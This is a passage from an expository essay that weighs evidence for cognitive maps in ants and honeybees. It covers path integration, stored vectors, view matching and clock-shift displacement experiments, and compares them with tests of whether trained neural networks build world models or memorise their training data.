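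This is better evidence than the first turns. An ant following a faint smell, or a mark the researchers had overlooked, would have searched at the true position. Only an ant relying on its compass would make the compass's errors. But a map built from the same faulty readings would be distorted in the same way. The experiment therefore shows that the ants got the positions of the feeders by path integration, but it does not rule out that they then put those positions on a map.

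It also can't show which subtraction the ants performed. They might have subtracted one stored food vector from the other, or compared the food vector for B with their running total, as in the simulation, and both give the same course. Voegeli and colleagues favor the running total because the ants had not been back inside the nest since setting out, so it would still have been valid.

### Vectors recalled at a familiar place

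The ants in the channels always reached the choice point on foot, with a valid running total. An insect that could recall the right vector when it recognised a place would be more flexible, because it could recover after losing track of its position.

Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, looked for this ability in bumblebees. They clipped the bees' wings so that they had to walk, and put them in a round, featureless arena 1.5 metres across, with a feeder in the middle. The only compass was a polarising filter overhead. For three days the bees foraged with the filter in one position, and then the researchers turned it by 90 degrees. A bee that used its running total would still head for the hive, since it had walked to the feeder under the turned filter. A bee that used a vector from the training days would go off at right angles to the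 hive. (Polarised light of this kind indicates an axis but not which way to go along it, so the researchers did not distinguish between opposite headings.)

Bees that the researchers carried from the hive entrance to the feeder had no outward walk to integrate. They still set off in straight lines, mostly along the axis from the training days. Their headings were too scattered to be statistically convincing on their own, but they differed from those of bees that had walked to the feeder.

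A later experiment gave a clearer result. Bees that walked to the feeder under the turned filter tended to follow the old vector at first, then switched to the correct one after several trips. Once a bee had headed home correctly on two trips in a row, the researchers carried it to the feeder for the next two. If the bee had only learned to ignore its old memory and trust its running total, it should now have been lost or gone back to the old direction. The 13 bees mostly took the new, correct axis but still did some searching where the old vector would have led, so they had stored a second home vector without erasing the first.

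Patel and colleagues suggest that bees might have a *vector map*, in which they link many such vectors to many familiar places and combine them to travel between places. In bumblebee brains, anatomists have found 15 to 20 neurons per hemisphere that match the storage cells in one model, which might limit how many vectors a bee can store. The idea goes well beyond the experiment, since the bees knew only one feeder and both of their stored vectors ran from there to the hive. Desert ants do not seem to recall stored vectors at a familiar feeder.

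All of these insects were walking. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, tested bees in flight. They trained honeybees to a feeder 12.4 metres along a patterned tunnel, then caught bees leaving the hive and sent them through a two-metre tunnel that pointed up to 45 degrees off course. On leaving it, the bees turned back towards where the feeder should have been. Bees that had never visited the feeder, and had only followed the dance of one that had, did the same. Individual headings varied widely, and only their average was accurate. The scatter was much too large to show whether the bees compared their running total with their food vector, which predicts a 52-degree turn after a 45-degree detour, or simply resumed their original bearing, which predicts a 45-degree turn.

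### The novel shortcut is no longer a test for a map

If an ant can take a novel shortcut by comparing a remembered vector with a running total of its movements, then such a shortcut is about as likely without a map as with one. The shortcut test that biologists took from Tolman therefore provides little evidence of a map.

The objection predates the ant data. Bennett's *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps* (1996) lists three simpler explanations that an experimenter has to exclude: the animal may have travelled the route before, it may be using path integration, or it may recognise familiar landmarks from a new angle and walk towards them. Bennett surveyed the claims for insects, birds, rodents, primates and humans, and found that no study had excluded both path integration and landmark recognition, even if every route was new. In one famous experiment, chimpanzees watched from an experimenter's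 arms as food was hidden around an enclosure, and then collected it by a shorter route, but they could have been heading for landmarks that they recognised near each hiding place. Bennett concluded that biologists should stop using the term "cognitive map".

The original evidence has also weakened. Tolman's best-known shortcut experiment used a "sunburst" maze. Rats first learned a roundabout route to food, then could choose among many paths fanning out from one point. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, reports that only about 17% of the studies using this design found a significant preference for the direct path. Tolman's maze also had a bright lamp behind the food, so the rats may have been walking towards the light.

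Németh, Stojić and Nadasdy (2025) complain in *Navigating space and the developing mind* that psychologists who study people still often mistakenly treat shortcuts as evidence of a cognitive map, even though path integration also makes shortcuts possible.

An ant that takes a shortcut must be able to do more than repeat learned routes or go home. But path integration combined with stored vectors could still explain the shortcut.

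### Do vectors with a common origin amount to a map?

One could object that this combination *is* a map. All of an ant's food vectors start at the nest and use the same compass, so each is a pair of coordinates in one frame fixed to the ground. If the ant has stored (0, 4.5) for one feeder and (4.03, 4.03) for the other, its memory already determines the distance and direction between them. On this view, Cruse and Wehner still give the ant a map but don't call it one.

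The objection is right that the ant remembers several places in one common frame. But a cognitive map must also let the animal set a course between any two of them, and the stored vectors may not allow this. In the simulation, the ant can set a course to any place it remembers, but every course starts from its present position according to its running total. If the total is wrong, every course will be wrong by the same amount, and recognising a familiar place does not correct the total.

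Cruse and Wehner proposed an experiment to test this difference. An experimenter catches an ant as it leaves the nest, when its running total is zero, and puts it down at site A, a familiar site that is now empty. If the distances are the same as in the channel experiment, an ant that works like the simulation will run its whole vector for B from where it stands, which is 5.7 metres at 45 degrees to the line from the nest to A. It will end up 4.5 metres from B, the same distance that the experimenter carried it. An ant that can tell from its surroundings that it is at A, and knows how A and B are related, will run 4.1 metres at 97 degrees to that line and reach B.

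According to Voegeli and colleagues, nobody has done this under well-controlled conditions in either ants or bees. Some preliminary, unpublished trials with desert ants gave negative results. This is partly why they hesitate to attribute even a vector map to ants, since they have no evidence that the stored vectors are tied to any familiar place except the nest. In honeybees, researchers have tried to distinguish the use of stored vectors from the use of a map by shifting the bees' internal clock, so that they misread the sun.

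An insect that passed the test might still be using vectors. A bumblebee that recognised A could recall its home vector from there, −A, and add its food vector for B to get B − A, the correct course. But this insect would recognise places, know where each lies in a common frame and be able to travel between them, so it would meet the definition of having a cognitive map, whatever form the memory took in its brain. The experiment can therefore show whether an insect can find its position from its surroundings or depends on an unbroken record of its own movements, but it cannot distinguish a map from vectors in general.

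Cruse and Wehner use a similar criterion, under which an animal has a cognitive map if it can use a memory outside the context in which the memory formed. They also hold that biologists should drop the cognitive map as an explanation if a decentralised network can account for the behaviour. They base this second claim on simplicity rather than on experimental results.

### A network that sums its moves

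Trained networks can do path integration too. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), small transformers that had learned to predict random walks on a grid had a code for each direction and averaged the codes of all the moves so far. Opposite directions had opposite codes, so the average gives the net displacement. Averaging also discards the order of the moves.

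A researcher can test for this mechanism by altering the list of moves. If a network only sums its moves, deleting an early move east should shift its estimated position one square west for the rest of the walk, and inserting a false move east should shift it one square east. Reordering the moves should not change the final estimate.

Changing the order of moves is especially useful where walls make the order matter. On the four-by-four board, west-east and east-west from the western edge lead to different columns. A network that only sums its moves will give the same position for both, so a network that gets both right must do more than sum them. But it might still keep just one running position, with a rule for the edges.

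If the list of moves is a network's only source of information about its position, deleting or falsifying moves can't show whether it sums the moves or has a map. Either kind of network would end up with the wrong position, as would a person with an accurate street plan who had been told the wrong starting address. The network needs a second source of information, such as a description of its surroundings, that could reveal the error. A network that can only sum will ignore this information, as the ants did when they ran away from their nest, but one with a map should be able to use it to correct its position.

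In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained networks to steer a simulated robot through virtual copies of real houses to a goal at given coordinates. The robot sensed only its own movement, yet it reached the goal 95% of the time in houses it had never been in. When the researchers erased the network's memory before each step, the success rate fell to almost zero.

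It would be natural to conclude that the robot had been living off path integration and lost its way without it. But the simulator did the path integration, giving the network its current position and heading, along with the goal's, at every step. Even without memory, the network had all it needed to compute the straight line to the goal. The trouble with that line is that it usually runs through walls. To get around them, the robot had to remember where it had bumped into things, and its performance kept improving until its memory covered about a thousand steps. (Erasing the memory also puts the network in a condition that it never met in training, which may account for part of the collapse.)

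The memory therefore held more than a home vector. To find out what else it held, the researchers let one robot travel from a start to a goal, then copied its final memory into a second robot's network, which they had trained to use such memories. On a scale where 100% means always succeeding by the shortest path, the second robot scored 85% on the same trip, and the first had scored 63%. The second robot did equally well going from the goal back to the start. Memories copied from an untrained network didn't improve performance over having no memory at all.

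Wijmans and colleagues call this memory an implicit map, but they use "map" to mean a spatial representation that enables intelligent behaviour such as taking shortcuts. Desert ants can meet that standard with stored vectors. The first robot's memory might consist of a chain of vectors from one turning point to the next, with the detours left out, which a second robot could follow in either direction. Such a chain would explain the shorter trips between the two ends of the route. It would be much less help to a robot travelling between two places that were both off the chain.

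## Ruling out matches to remembered views

An ant can find its way home along a familiar route even when its home vector is useless. *CATER*, a paper on tracking ants in the field, describes an experiment in which ants carried food home from a feeder. On each ant's second trip, researchers caught it just before it entered the nest and put it back at the feeder. Its home vector was now close to zero, and these ants do not use scent trails. After some searching, all 14 ants retraced their earlier routes. An animal that gets home without path integration may be matching what it sees to remembered views, so it doesn't necessarily have a map.

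### Bees, cylinders and apparent size

The snapshot explanation comes from honeybee experiments that Cartwright and Collett published between 1979 and 1983. In *How Honey Bees Know Their Distance from a Near-By Visual Landmark* (1979), they trained a single bee to drink sugar water from a small dish on a white table, with a cylinder always at the same distance to one side. They repeatedly moved the dish and cylinder together so that the bee would learn to rely on the cylinder. Every half hour they removed the dish and filmed where the returning bee searched.

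One bee had learned to find food 35 centimetres from the cylinder. When the researchers substituted a larger cylinder, it searched farther away, and with a smaller one it searched closer in. Simple geometry explains why. If a cylinder of width *w* has its centre at distance *d* from the bee, it takes up an angle α in the bee's view, where

sin(α/2) = *w* / 2*d*

Doubling *w* leaves the angle unchanged only if *d* doubles too. A bee that matched nothing but this angle would therefore search 70 centimetres from a cylinder twice as wide. (The cylinder would also have to be twice as tall, or its width and its height would match at different distances.)

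According to Cheng (2000), in *How honeybees find a place*, the bees in Cartwright and Collett's later work searched farther from larger landmarks, but the distance grew by less than the visual angle alone would predict, and some bees hardly changed it at all. *The Role of Landscapes and Landmarks in Bee Navigation* (Kheradmand and Nieh, 2019) reports a closer match, with the bees searching where the enlarged landmarks looked as big as they had in training.

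Cartwright trained bees to feed from a bottle cap 50 centimetres from a cylinder, then replaced the cylinder with one of a different size and set out two empty caps. One cap was at the old distance, and the other was where the new cylinder looked about as large as the old one had during training. The bees consistently chose the cap at the old distance. Cartwright and Collett concluded that some bees judge distance by motion parallax, the speed at which an object's image moves across the eye as the bee flies.

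Even a perfect doubling of the search distance would not have ruled out a map, because an animal with a map would also search twice as far away if it judged its distance from the cylinder by how large the cylinder looked. Cartwright and Collett nevertheless rejected a map in *How honey bees use landmarks to guide their return* (1982). They concluded that bees store something like a two-dimensional snapshot taken from the food source, and they reproduced the bees' searching with a computer model that had no map.

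The model insect moves to bring each landmark to its remembered position on the eye. It then moves towards landmarks that look too small and away from those that look too large. It must distinguish landmarks from the background and keep its present view and the snapshot in the same compass alignment. Real bees seem to keep this alignment simply by facing one way. Cheng describes bees that nearly always faced magnetic south as they searched, so each landmark had only one correct position on the eye.

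### Sliding one panorama over another

Later models avoid both requirements by comparing whole panoramas. Their main tool is the *rotational image difference function*, which Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014), in *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, applied to reconstructed skylines from a disputed bee experiment. It works as follows:

1. Take the panorama that the insect stored while facing a useful direction, such as the way home, at the coarse resolution of its eyes.
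2. Take the panorama at its present location.
3. Slide one over the other horizontally, a degree or two at a time, all the way round.
4. At each step, calculate how much the two differ.
5. Head in the direction that gives the smallest difference.

If S is the stored panorama, C the current one, φ the angle of the shift and *N* the number of pixels, the difference is

D(φ) = √( Σ [C(*u* + φ, *v*) − S(*u*, *v*)]² / *N* )

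where *u* and *v* are a pixel's horizontal and vertical positions. As a toy example, imagine an ant that sees only the height of the trees in four directions. When it last faced home, the heights were 5 ahead, 1 to the right, 2 behind and 3 to the left. It now stands somewhere else and tries each way of facing:

| Turn | Heights ahead, right, behind, left | Difference from stored view |
|---|---|---|
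| None | 3, 6, 1, 2 | 2.8 |
| Quarter-turn right | 6, 1, 2, 3 | 0.5 |
| Half-turn | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 2.6 |
| Quarter-turn left | 2, 3, 6, 1 | 2.9 |

The ant should turn right. The match isn't perfect, because the trees ahead look taller than before, but it is much better than the others.

Matching the current view to a remembered one can give an insect a homeward direction from a place it has never visited. If the insect moves 10 metres, a tree 100 metres away shifts by less than six degrees in its view. Neighbouring places therefore look much alike to an insect facing the same way, and the best match gives the direction it was facing when it stored the view. *Opponent processes in visual memories*, which models navigation in ants, gives the method a range of tens of metres in complex outdoor surroundings.

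The recovered direction is sometimes wrong. Suppose a bee stored a view at the feeder while facing the hive. If an experimenter releases it to one side of the feeder, the recovered direction takes it roughly towards the hive. If the experimenter releases it on the far side of the hive, the same direction takes it further away. An insect can reduce this problem by storing views that face the nest from several sides. Many ants can do this because they walk in loops around the nest before they begin to forage.

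Researchers can estimate in advance how useful a stored view will be at a release site. *What view information is most important in the homeward navigation of an Australian bull ant, Myrmecia midas?* does this by subtracting the smallest image difference from the average image difference. The result is 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7 in the toy example, and would be zero on a plain with a featureless horizon. But such figures describe only the information in the scene. *Quantifying navigational information* notes that nobody knows how small a difference between images an insect can detect.

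### Following a route by familiarity

A single snapshot guides an insect only near the place where it was taken. A chain of snapshots could cover a whole route, but the insect would have to decide where to take each one and recognise when to move on to the next. *A Model of Ant Route Navigation Driven by Scene Familiarity* (Baddeley, Graham and colleagues, 2012) describes a model in which the insect does neither.

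Their simulated ant walks home once by path integration, storing a view every few centimetres. On later trips it turns on the spot, compares what it sees in each direction with all the stored views, and takes a 10-centimetre step in the direction that matches best. An ant faces the way it walks, so if a view looks familiar, the ant is probably facing the way it walked before. The simulated ant doesn't need a compass or need to know how far along the route it is. In a landscape of dark silhouettes, it reached the nest on eight of nine attempts. In the failed attempt, a tussock filled its view and drew it off course.

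Baddeley and colleagues also replaced the stored images with a small neural network trained to output how familiar a view was. This too produced routes like those of real ants, so an insect needn't keep a separate picture of every scene to navigate this way.

The simulated ant could follow a route in only one direction. Similarly, a real ant that knows the way from its nest to a feeder does not necessarily know the way back. An ant with a map of the route should be able to follow it both ways.

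Matching also predicts that an insect will navigate worse the less its surroundings resemble its stored views. In the simulation, the chosen directions became unreliable outside a corridor around the training route. Where no stored view is informative, matching should fail altogether, and the insect will need another method. On unfamiliar ground, ants fall back on their home vector. Schwarz, Wystrach and Cheng (2017) report in *Ants’ navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* that one Australian species abandons this vector sooner if the site looks less like the area around its nest.

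An insect that steers purely by familiarity should be unaffected if an experimenter interferes with its compass. Other versions of the explanation do not predict this. Cartwright and Collett's model needs an outside reference to align the two views, and *Updating an allocentric goal from lateralised egocentric visual memories* proposes that ants use remembered views to update a goal direction fixed to the world. If an ant goes astray when an experimenter misleads its compass, the result therefore rules out only the simplest kind of matching.

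### Networks that answer by resemblance

A trained network could do something similar by treating a new input like the training cases it most resembles. It would not need to contain a list of those cases, just as Baddeley and colleagues' small network contained no pictures. This works well when similar inputs have similar answers, as with panoramas from neighbouring places. It works badly on the four-by-four board, where two long lists of moves can differ only in the first move and still end on different squares.

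The simplest check is to find the training case most similar to each test case and discard the test case if the two are too close. Removing only exact copies is not enough, since a network could recall a training case with slightly different wording. Qin and colleagues used random three-letter names for a similar purpose.

*How Many Candidates Does a One-Step World Model Need?* (2026) describes a direct test for memorisation. Suppose a situation has four equally likely outcomes. A network that has learned only how the world works should pick the one that happened a quarter of the time. If it does better than that on its training cases, it must have memorised some of them. The test doesn't show whether the network relies on those memories in new situations.

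Another check is to test how well a competing program can predict using only resemblance to remembered views. Malato and Hautamäki (2025), in *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory*, did this for video games. They recorded play and trained a network to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, but trained nothing to predict what happens next. Their program finds a recorded frame that resembles the current one and in which the player took the same action, then uses the frame that followed as its prediction. It repeats the search from that frame to predict up to 20 steps ahead.

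PlaNet is an older network that learns to predict the next state. In a racing game, the best version of the search through old recordings was about as good as PlaNet one step ahead and better over 20 steps. In Minecraft, the search produced sharper but more erratic pictures than PlaNet. PlaNet may still have learned something about how these games work, but its scores can't be the evidence for that, since the search does as well without learning to predict the next state.

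Researchers can also plot a network's performance against the distance between each test case and the nearest training case. Biochemists do this for co-folding networks, which predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule, or ligand, bound to it. The Runs N' Poses benchmark has 2,600 examples that postdate the networks' training data, each scored for similarity to the training set. According to *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (2026), the benchmark shows that the networks largely memorise how ligands sit. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports that AlphaFold3's most confident prediction was right 29% of the time on 90 of the least similar ligands.

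A network that answers by matching new cases to similar training cases should do worse as the new cases become less similar. But such a decline doesn't prove that the network is matching, because unusual cases may be harder, and a network with a rough model of chemistry might also do worse on them. A useful comparison on the same graph is the performance of a nearest-neighbour program, which copies the answer from the most similar training case. If the program's performance collapses while the network's holds steady, the network must be doing more than copying.

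### A test on video generators

Some researchers credit video generators with implicit world models because the motion in their clips looks realistic. In *PhysWeep*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested whether three of these generators had learned physical laws or were relying on familiar cases. In one test, they gave a generator a picture of a projectile and a text prompt specifying the gravity, tracked the object through the resulting clip, and calculated the gravity that would have produced its path.

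They treated gravitational accelerations between 5 and 15 metres per second squared as common in ordinary video. A generator that had learned the law should produce whatever gravity they requested. One that copied the nearest familiar value should follow requests within that range but produce the nearest limit for requests outside it, so requests for 20 and 25 would both produce 15. Alternatively, the generator might drift back to a single default, such as the earth's gravity.

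Two of the three generators did none of these things. Their results depended on the random seed (the number that starts the generation process) and hardly at all on the request. With a given seed, one generator produced nearly the same gravity whatever the request. The tracking method recovered the correct values from simulated video, so tracking errors don't explain these results.

This counts against copying the value nearest to the request, but each seed might still have triggered a remembered kind of motion. Khanbayov and Kurban had no access to the training videos, so they had to guess what was familiar, and their simple drawn scenes were unlike most real footage. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) reports more success after further training. Six video networks learned a nonlinear law for an object swinging in an earthquake, even though the law's terms accounted for only 0.74%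 of the squared displacement in the training data. But the networks could not start the swing from a single frame.

### Fixing the level of similarity

All of these checks need a measure of similarity, and the choice of measure can decide the result. *MIRAGE* (2026) examined how well co-folding networks predict binding strength. The networks' accuracy depended on whether the training data included related proteins, not on whether it included similar ligands. Plotting accuracy only against ligand similarity would have shown no sign of memorisation.

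If the measure of similarity is abstract enough, finding the most similar stored example amounts to modelling. Suppose two lists of moves on the four-by-four board count as similar if they end on the same square. A program that copied the answer from the most similar stored list would then need only sixteen lists, one for each square, to be right every time. But to find that list, it would have to work out where the counter is, which is what a world model does.

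The same ambiguity arises with bees. In *Generalization of navigation memory in honeybees*, Bullinger, Greggers and Menzel (2023) caught bees from five home areas and released them in an unfamiliar area with no tall landmarks. The groups searched in different patterns, which random search could not explain. The researchers argue that the bees were generalising from long ground features near their hives, such as channels, and that matching panoramas played little or no part. Yet a bee that treats an unfamiliar channel like one near its hive is still responding to a resemblance, even if it is more abstract than a pixel-by-pixel match.

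A researcher should choose how to measure similarity between inputs, and the cutoff for calling them similar, before seeing the results. The measure should be calculable from the inputs without working out the state of the world. For lists of moves, it could be the number of moves that must be changed, added or removed to turn one list into the other. If a network is right on lists that are far from every training list, and copying the nearest list's answer would be wrong, then similarity by that measure can't explain its success. Local rules might still explain it, as some researchers suspect they do for game-playing networks.

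## Displacement experiments with bees and what they settled

Path integration, stored vectors and view matching can each bring an insect home along a familiar route, but they imply different behaviour when an experimenter moves the insect somewhere else. Most of the evidence for a map in honeybees comes from such displacement tests. The title of a 2014 paper on one of these tests included the words "proves bees use a cognitive map", and thirteen biologists replied in the same journal that the test did not prove this.

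### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter trains a bee to fly between its hive and a feeder, catches it as it leaves the feeder for home, carries it in a dark box to a third place and releases it there. The release site is usually somewhere the bee could have seen on the exploratory flights honeybees make before they start foraging. As with the displaced ants, the journey in the box leaves the bee's home vector unchanged.

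What the bee should do next depends on how it navigates. The table assumes that it can do path integration in every case.

| Situation | Stored vectors | View matching | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bee does not recognise its surroundings | Flies the course from feeder to hive, then searches | The same | The same |
| It recognises its surroundings | Flies the compass course it has stored for the landmarks nearby | Turns until the scene resembles a view it stored while facing home, and flies that way | Works out the course home from where it is |
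| It recognises them, but its sun compass is wrong | Goes wrong by the same angle as the compass | Flies home, if it can align the views without the compass | Flies home, if landmarks fix the directions on the map |
| Its goal is a place it has only learned about from another bee | Can get there by adding vectors | Has no views to follow to that place | Can set a course there |

All three explanations predict the same mistake when the bee doesn't recognise its surroundings, so the mistake is no evidence against a map. Flying home from surroundings it recognises is no evidence for a map. To tell the explanations apart, the experimenter has to interfere with something that only some of them depend on, such as the compass, or give the bee a goal for which it has no stored views.

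### From vanishing bearings to radar

In his 1986 experiment, Gould caught bees on their way out to a feeder and carried them to another site. He reported that they flew straight towards the feeder, not along the course they would have taken from the hive. The biologist Fred Dyer published a similar experiment in 1991. When his bees could not see the landmarks of their usual route from the release site, they flew the compass course they would have taken from the hive. Gould's bees might therefore have been heading for landmarks they could see.

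Dyer hid the landmarks that a bee would need to find its place on a map, so his result did not show that bees lack one.

In these early experiments, observers watched each bee until it was out of sight and noted its direction. They saw only the first part of the flight, when a bee that has not yet noticed the displacement would behave the same way under every explanation. Harmonic radar let researchers follow the rest of the flight. They glue an antenna weighing about ten milligrams to the bee's back. The antenna returns the radar signal at twice the original frequency, so the receiver can distinguish the bee from everything else in the field.

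Menzel and colleagues published the first such study of displaced bees' homing in 2005. The bees first flew the wrong vector, as expected from earlier work, then searched in loops, and then flew straight home from places where earlier observers could not have seen them. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, reports that about two thirds of the bees went directly to the hive. The others flew to the feeder first and then home along the trained route, but only a tenth of these landed at the feeder, and none searched there.

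A home vector alone would not easily explain these flights, since it had already taken the bees to the wrong place. But a bee that recognised a landmark could have recalled a vector from it, and one that recognised the scene around the feeder could have steered towards the feeder and then followed its usual route.

Menzel argues that view matching is unlikely because the horizon was nearly flat and the flights were fast and straight. Straight flights are evidence against a bee moving back and forth to reduce the mismatch with a snapshot, but a bee could also fly straight by recovering a heading from a stored view and then holding it.

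In a later experiment, Menzel and colleagues trained bees to fly along a gravel road and released them among other paths parallel to it. Seven of the eight flights that Menzel presents as representative began with the learned vector. The bees turned for home at many different points, some while still flying the vector and others after searching, so no single landmark can have triggered the turn. They also tended to follow the parallel paths, as if these were the familiar road.

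In *Honeybees Learn Landscape Features during Exploratory Orientation Flights*, Degen, Kirbach and colleagues displaced bees that had made only one exploratory flight. The bees flew home faster and straighter from the area they had explored than from an area they had not. This rules out the idea that bees find the hive by its smell or by chance, but it doesn't show whether they use a map, stored vectors or stored views, because bees would have to learn any of these on such flights.

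### Shifting the bees' clocks

The 2014 experiment directly tested one of these rival explanations. A honeybee uses the sun as a compass and corrects for the sun's movement with its internal clock. Suppose the clock has stopped at nine in the morning, when the sun is in the southeast. To fly northwest, the bee keeps the sun behind it. If it is really three in the afternoon, the sun is in the southwest, and keeping it behind takes the bee northeast.

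A bee follows its stored vectors by the sun, so if its internal clock is wrong, every home vector it recalls should point the wrong way, whichever landmark it recognises. A map that relates landmarks to one another should still work, because the bee can take its direction from the landmarks.

Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014), in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, used a general anaesthetic to shift bees' internal clocks. In a large, flat field near Klein Lüben in northeastern Germany, they caught bees leaving a feeder at nine in the morning and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group spent six hours under anaesthetic, while the controls stayed awake in a similar dark container.

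For the first experiment, the researchers chose a release site where nothing rose more than two degrees above the horizon, which is roughly the finest detail a bee's eye can resolve. The ground had patches of different grass, some clover, and two irrigation channels that bees could see only from almost directly above. The hive stood beside one channel. They had removed the feeder, and no other trained bees were flying between its former site and the hive.

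Both groups started in the wrong direction. The controls flew on an average bearing of 322 degrees, roughly northwest, the direction they would have flown to get home from the feeder. The treated bees flew on an average bearing of 24 degrees, a little east of north. The 62-degree difference was in the direction a slow clock would produce.

On these first flights, the controls reached the irrigation channel that led to their hive, but the treated bees ended up in open pasture with far fewer landmarks. Yet 19 of the 24 treated bees got home, compared with 11 of the 13 controls. After the initial vector flight, the treated bees that got home took an average of 154 seconds and flew 1,687 metres, compared with 140 seconds and 1,452 metres for the controls. None of these differences was statistically significant.

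In the second experiment, a row of bushes visible from the release sites ran between the hive and the feeder. This time even the first flights hardly differed, with average bearings of 276 degrees for the treated bees and 271 for the controls. Ten of the 12 treated bees and seven of the eight controls got home. Bees flew a shorter total distance than in the first experiment, although they were released farther from the hive.

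Cheeseman and colleagues concluded that sun-based home vectors could not explain how the bees got home, and that bees must have a map that includes distances and directions. They allowed that bees might still add vectors under other conditions, such as after training to two feeders.

### How strong is a finding of no difference?

The argument against stored vectors depends on the treated bees doing as well as the controls. An ordinary significance test can't establish this, because a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. Cheeseman and colleagues therefore also calculated Bayes factors, the last factor in the version of Bayes' rule given earlier:

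BF = P(data | no effect) / P(data | some effect)

Calculating a Bayes factor for the return rates requires assuming a range for the anaesthetic's possible effect and averaging the probability of the data over that range. If the anaesthetic could have done anything from no harm to stopping nearly every bee from getting home, the Bayes factor was 3.54 in favour of no effect. If it could have lowered the return rate by at most 20%, the factor was 1.05. Someone who started with even odds would end up 78% confident of no effect in the first case, but only 51% confident in the second.

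A simplified calculation shows why the answer changes so much. Suppose that untreated bees get home exactly 85% of the time, and compare this with particular return rates for treated bees:

| True return rate of treated bees | Chance that exactly 19 of 24 get home | Support for 85% over this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 14.7% | – |
| 75% | 17.6% | 0.8 to 1 |
| 65% | 6.2% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 50% | 0.25% | 58 to 1 |

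The result is strong evidence against a return rate of 50% and weak evidence against 65%, but it slightly favours 75% over no effect. An alternative that allows for disastrous effects includes many return rates that the data contradict, so it fits the data poorly on average, which makes "no effect" seem better by comparison. If we exclude those rates, the two hypotheses make nearly the same predictions, and 24 bees are too few to distinguish them.

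The appropriate alternative depends on what the rival explanation predicts. Cheeseman and colleagues expected bees with stored vectors to become even more lost, so they had some reason to allow for a large effect. But this prediction is less firm than it looks. A bee that recalled a new home vector at every landmark it passed, each wrong by 62 degrees, would curve in towards the hive along a spiral about twice as long as the straight line, and could still get home.

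The shape of the flight is therefore better evidence than whether the bee arrived. Cheeseman and colleagues report that after the search, the treated bees headed for the hive as accurately as the controls. They support this with individual flight tracks and maps of where the bees flew, but their main statistical tests compared return rates, times and distances. The treated bees' flights were about 16% longer on average, but these distances include the search as well as the flight home. The tracks make a simple version of the stored-vector explanation unlikely, though 3.54 is a poor measure of how unlikely because it comes only from counting arrivals.

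The second experiment has the same problem with sample size. The average first bearings differed by only five degrees, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −29 to 52 degrees, so the data don't rule out a shift of 40 degrees. The treated bees that got home took 173 seconds, against 95 for the controls, but with so few bees and such variable times, this difference wasn't significant either.

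### The reply by Cheung and colleagues

The reply by Cheung and colleagues mostly left the statistics alone and attacked the step from "not sun-based vectors" to "a map". Its main argument has four premises:

1. Behaviour proves that an animal has a map only if no other known mechanism can explain it.
2. The experiment tested only one other mechanism, compass courses attached to landmarks.
3. Insects can also steer by comparing what they see with stored views, and can do this without a sun compass.
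4. The field probably contained enough visual information for bees to get home this way.

The first premise sets a high standard, but a paper that claims proof should meet it. The second is correct. Experiments on ants and the models of view matching described earlier support the third. It is the most damaging because view matching without a compass predicts what Cheeseman and colleagues found, which is that the treated bees set off in the wrong direction but get home as well as the controls.

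Cheung and colleagues also identified an odd assumption in the original argument by Cheeseman and colleagues, that the bees had enough visual information to recognise where they were but not enough to guide them home without a map.

Much therefore depends on the fourth premise. Cheeseman and colleagues had not analysed what the bees could see, so their critics built a virtual model of the landscape, estimating the distances of tree lines from Google Maps and the heights of the trees from two photographs in the paper's supplement. They then compared the skyline at the feeder with the skylines at two release points, at a resolution of four degrees. At both points, the part of the skyline that best matched the view from the feeder towards the hive was close to the true direction of the hive.

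This shows only that the skyline could have guided the bees. The two release points were those listed for the second experiment, in which the bushes were in view. The reconstruction is less relevant to the first experiment, where Cheeseman and colleagues had taken more care to exclude the skyline. Cheung and colleagues add that real bees would have stored many more views than the model used, including views of the ground.

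The critics also argue that the anaesthetic might have erased the bees' home vector instead of shifting their clock. In one of the experiments, the direction that a shifted clock predicted happened to coincide with the direction of the trained feeder. At least 8 of the 24 treated bees in the first experiment, and 7 of the 12 in the second, flew to the feeder first. If the bees had lost their home vector and were following familiar views, the experiment did not even rule out stored vectors, because it never put the bees' sun compass in conflict with the landscape.

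But the feeder can account for only some of the flights, since as many as 16 of the treated bees in the first experiment did not go there first. Cheung and colleagues suggest that these bees were heading for the route between feeder and hive or for dominant features of the landscape. With that many possible targets, view matching could explain almost any first bearing after the fact, whereas the clock-shift explanation predicted the direction of the turn in advance.

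Cheeseman and colleagues published a reply, which Menzel, a co-author of the original study, thinks fully rebutted the criticism. By his account, they argued that there is no evidence that bees can see detail finer than the known resolution of their eyes, and that a shifted clock takes days to readjust. The second point has experimental support, since anaesthetised bees had kept visiting feeders at the wrong time for several days. This makes a real clock shift likely, but it does not rule out that the anaesthetic also damaged the home vector.

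The point about resolution is less convincing. The reconstruction shaded each pixel grey according to how much of it the trees covered, so a low tree line could slightly darken a pixel even if it was too short for the eye to make out its shape. An experiment would have to test whether a flying bee can use such faint differences. This answer also applies only to the skyline, and Cheeseman and colleagues held that the bees got home by structures on the ground.

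Menzel argues more broadly that biologists should not apply what they know about ants to bees. He estimates that the bees in most of his group's experiments flew three to seven metres above the ground. From that height a bee can see the layout of fields, paths and ditches, some hundreds of metres long, which an ant has to piece together from partial views. These views may well make it easier for a bee than for an ant to build a map, but they would also make view matching more effective.

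Dyer, who had failed to find Gould's shortcut in 1991, told Scientific American that the experiment was good evidence against the idea that bees navigate by adding vectors measured relative to the sun, but that he was not yet convinced that bees have a map. He was also one of the thirteen who signed the reply. The experiment did make vector addition less likely, provided that the anaesthetic worked as intended, but it did not help decide between a map and view matching.

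### Bees that have only followed a dance

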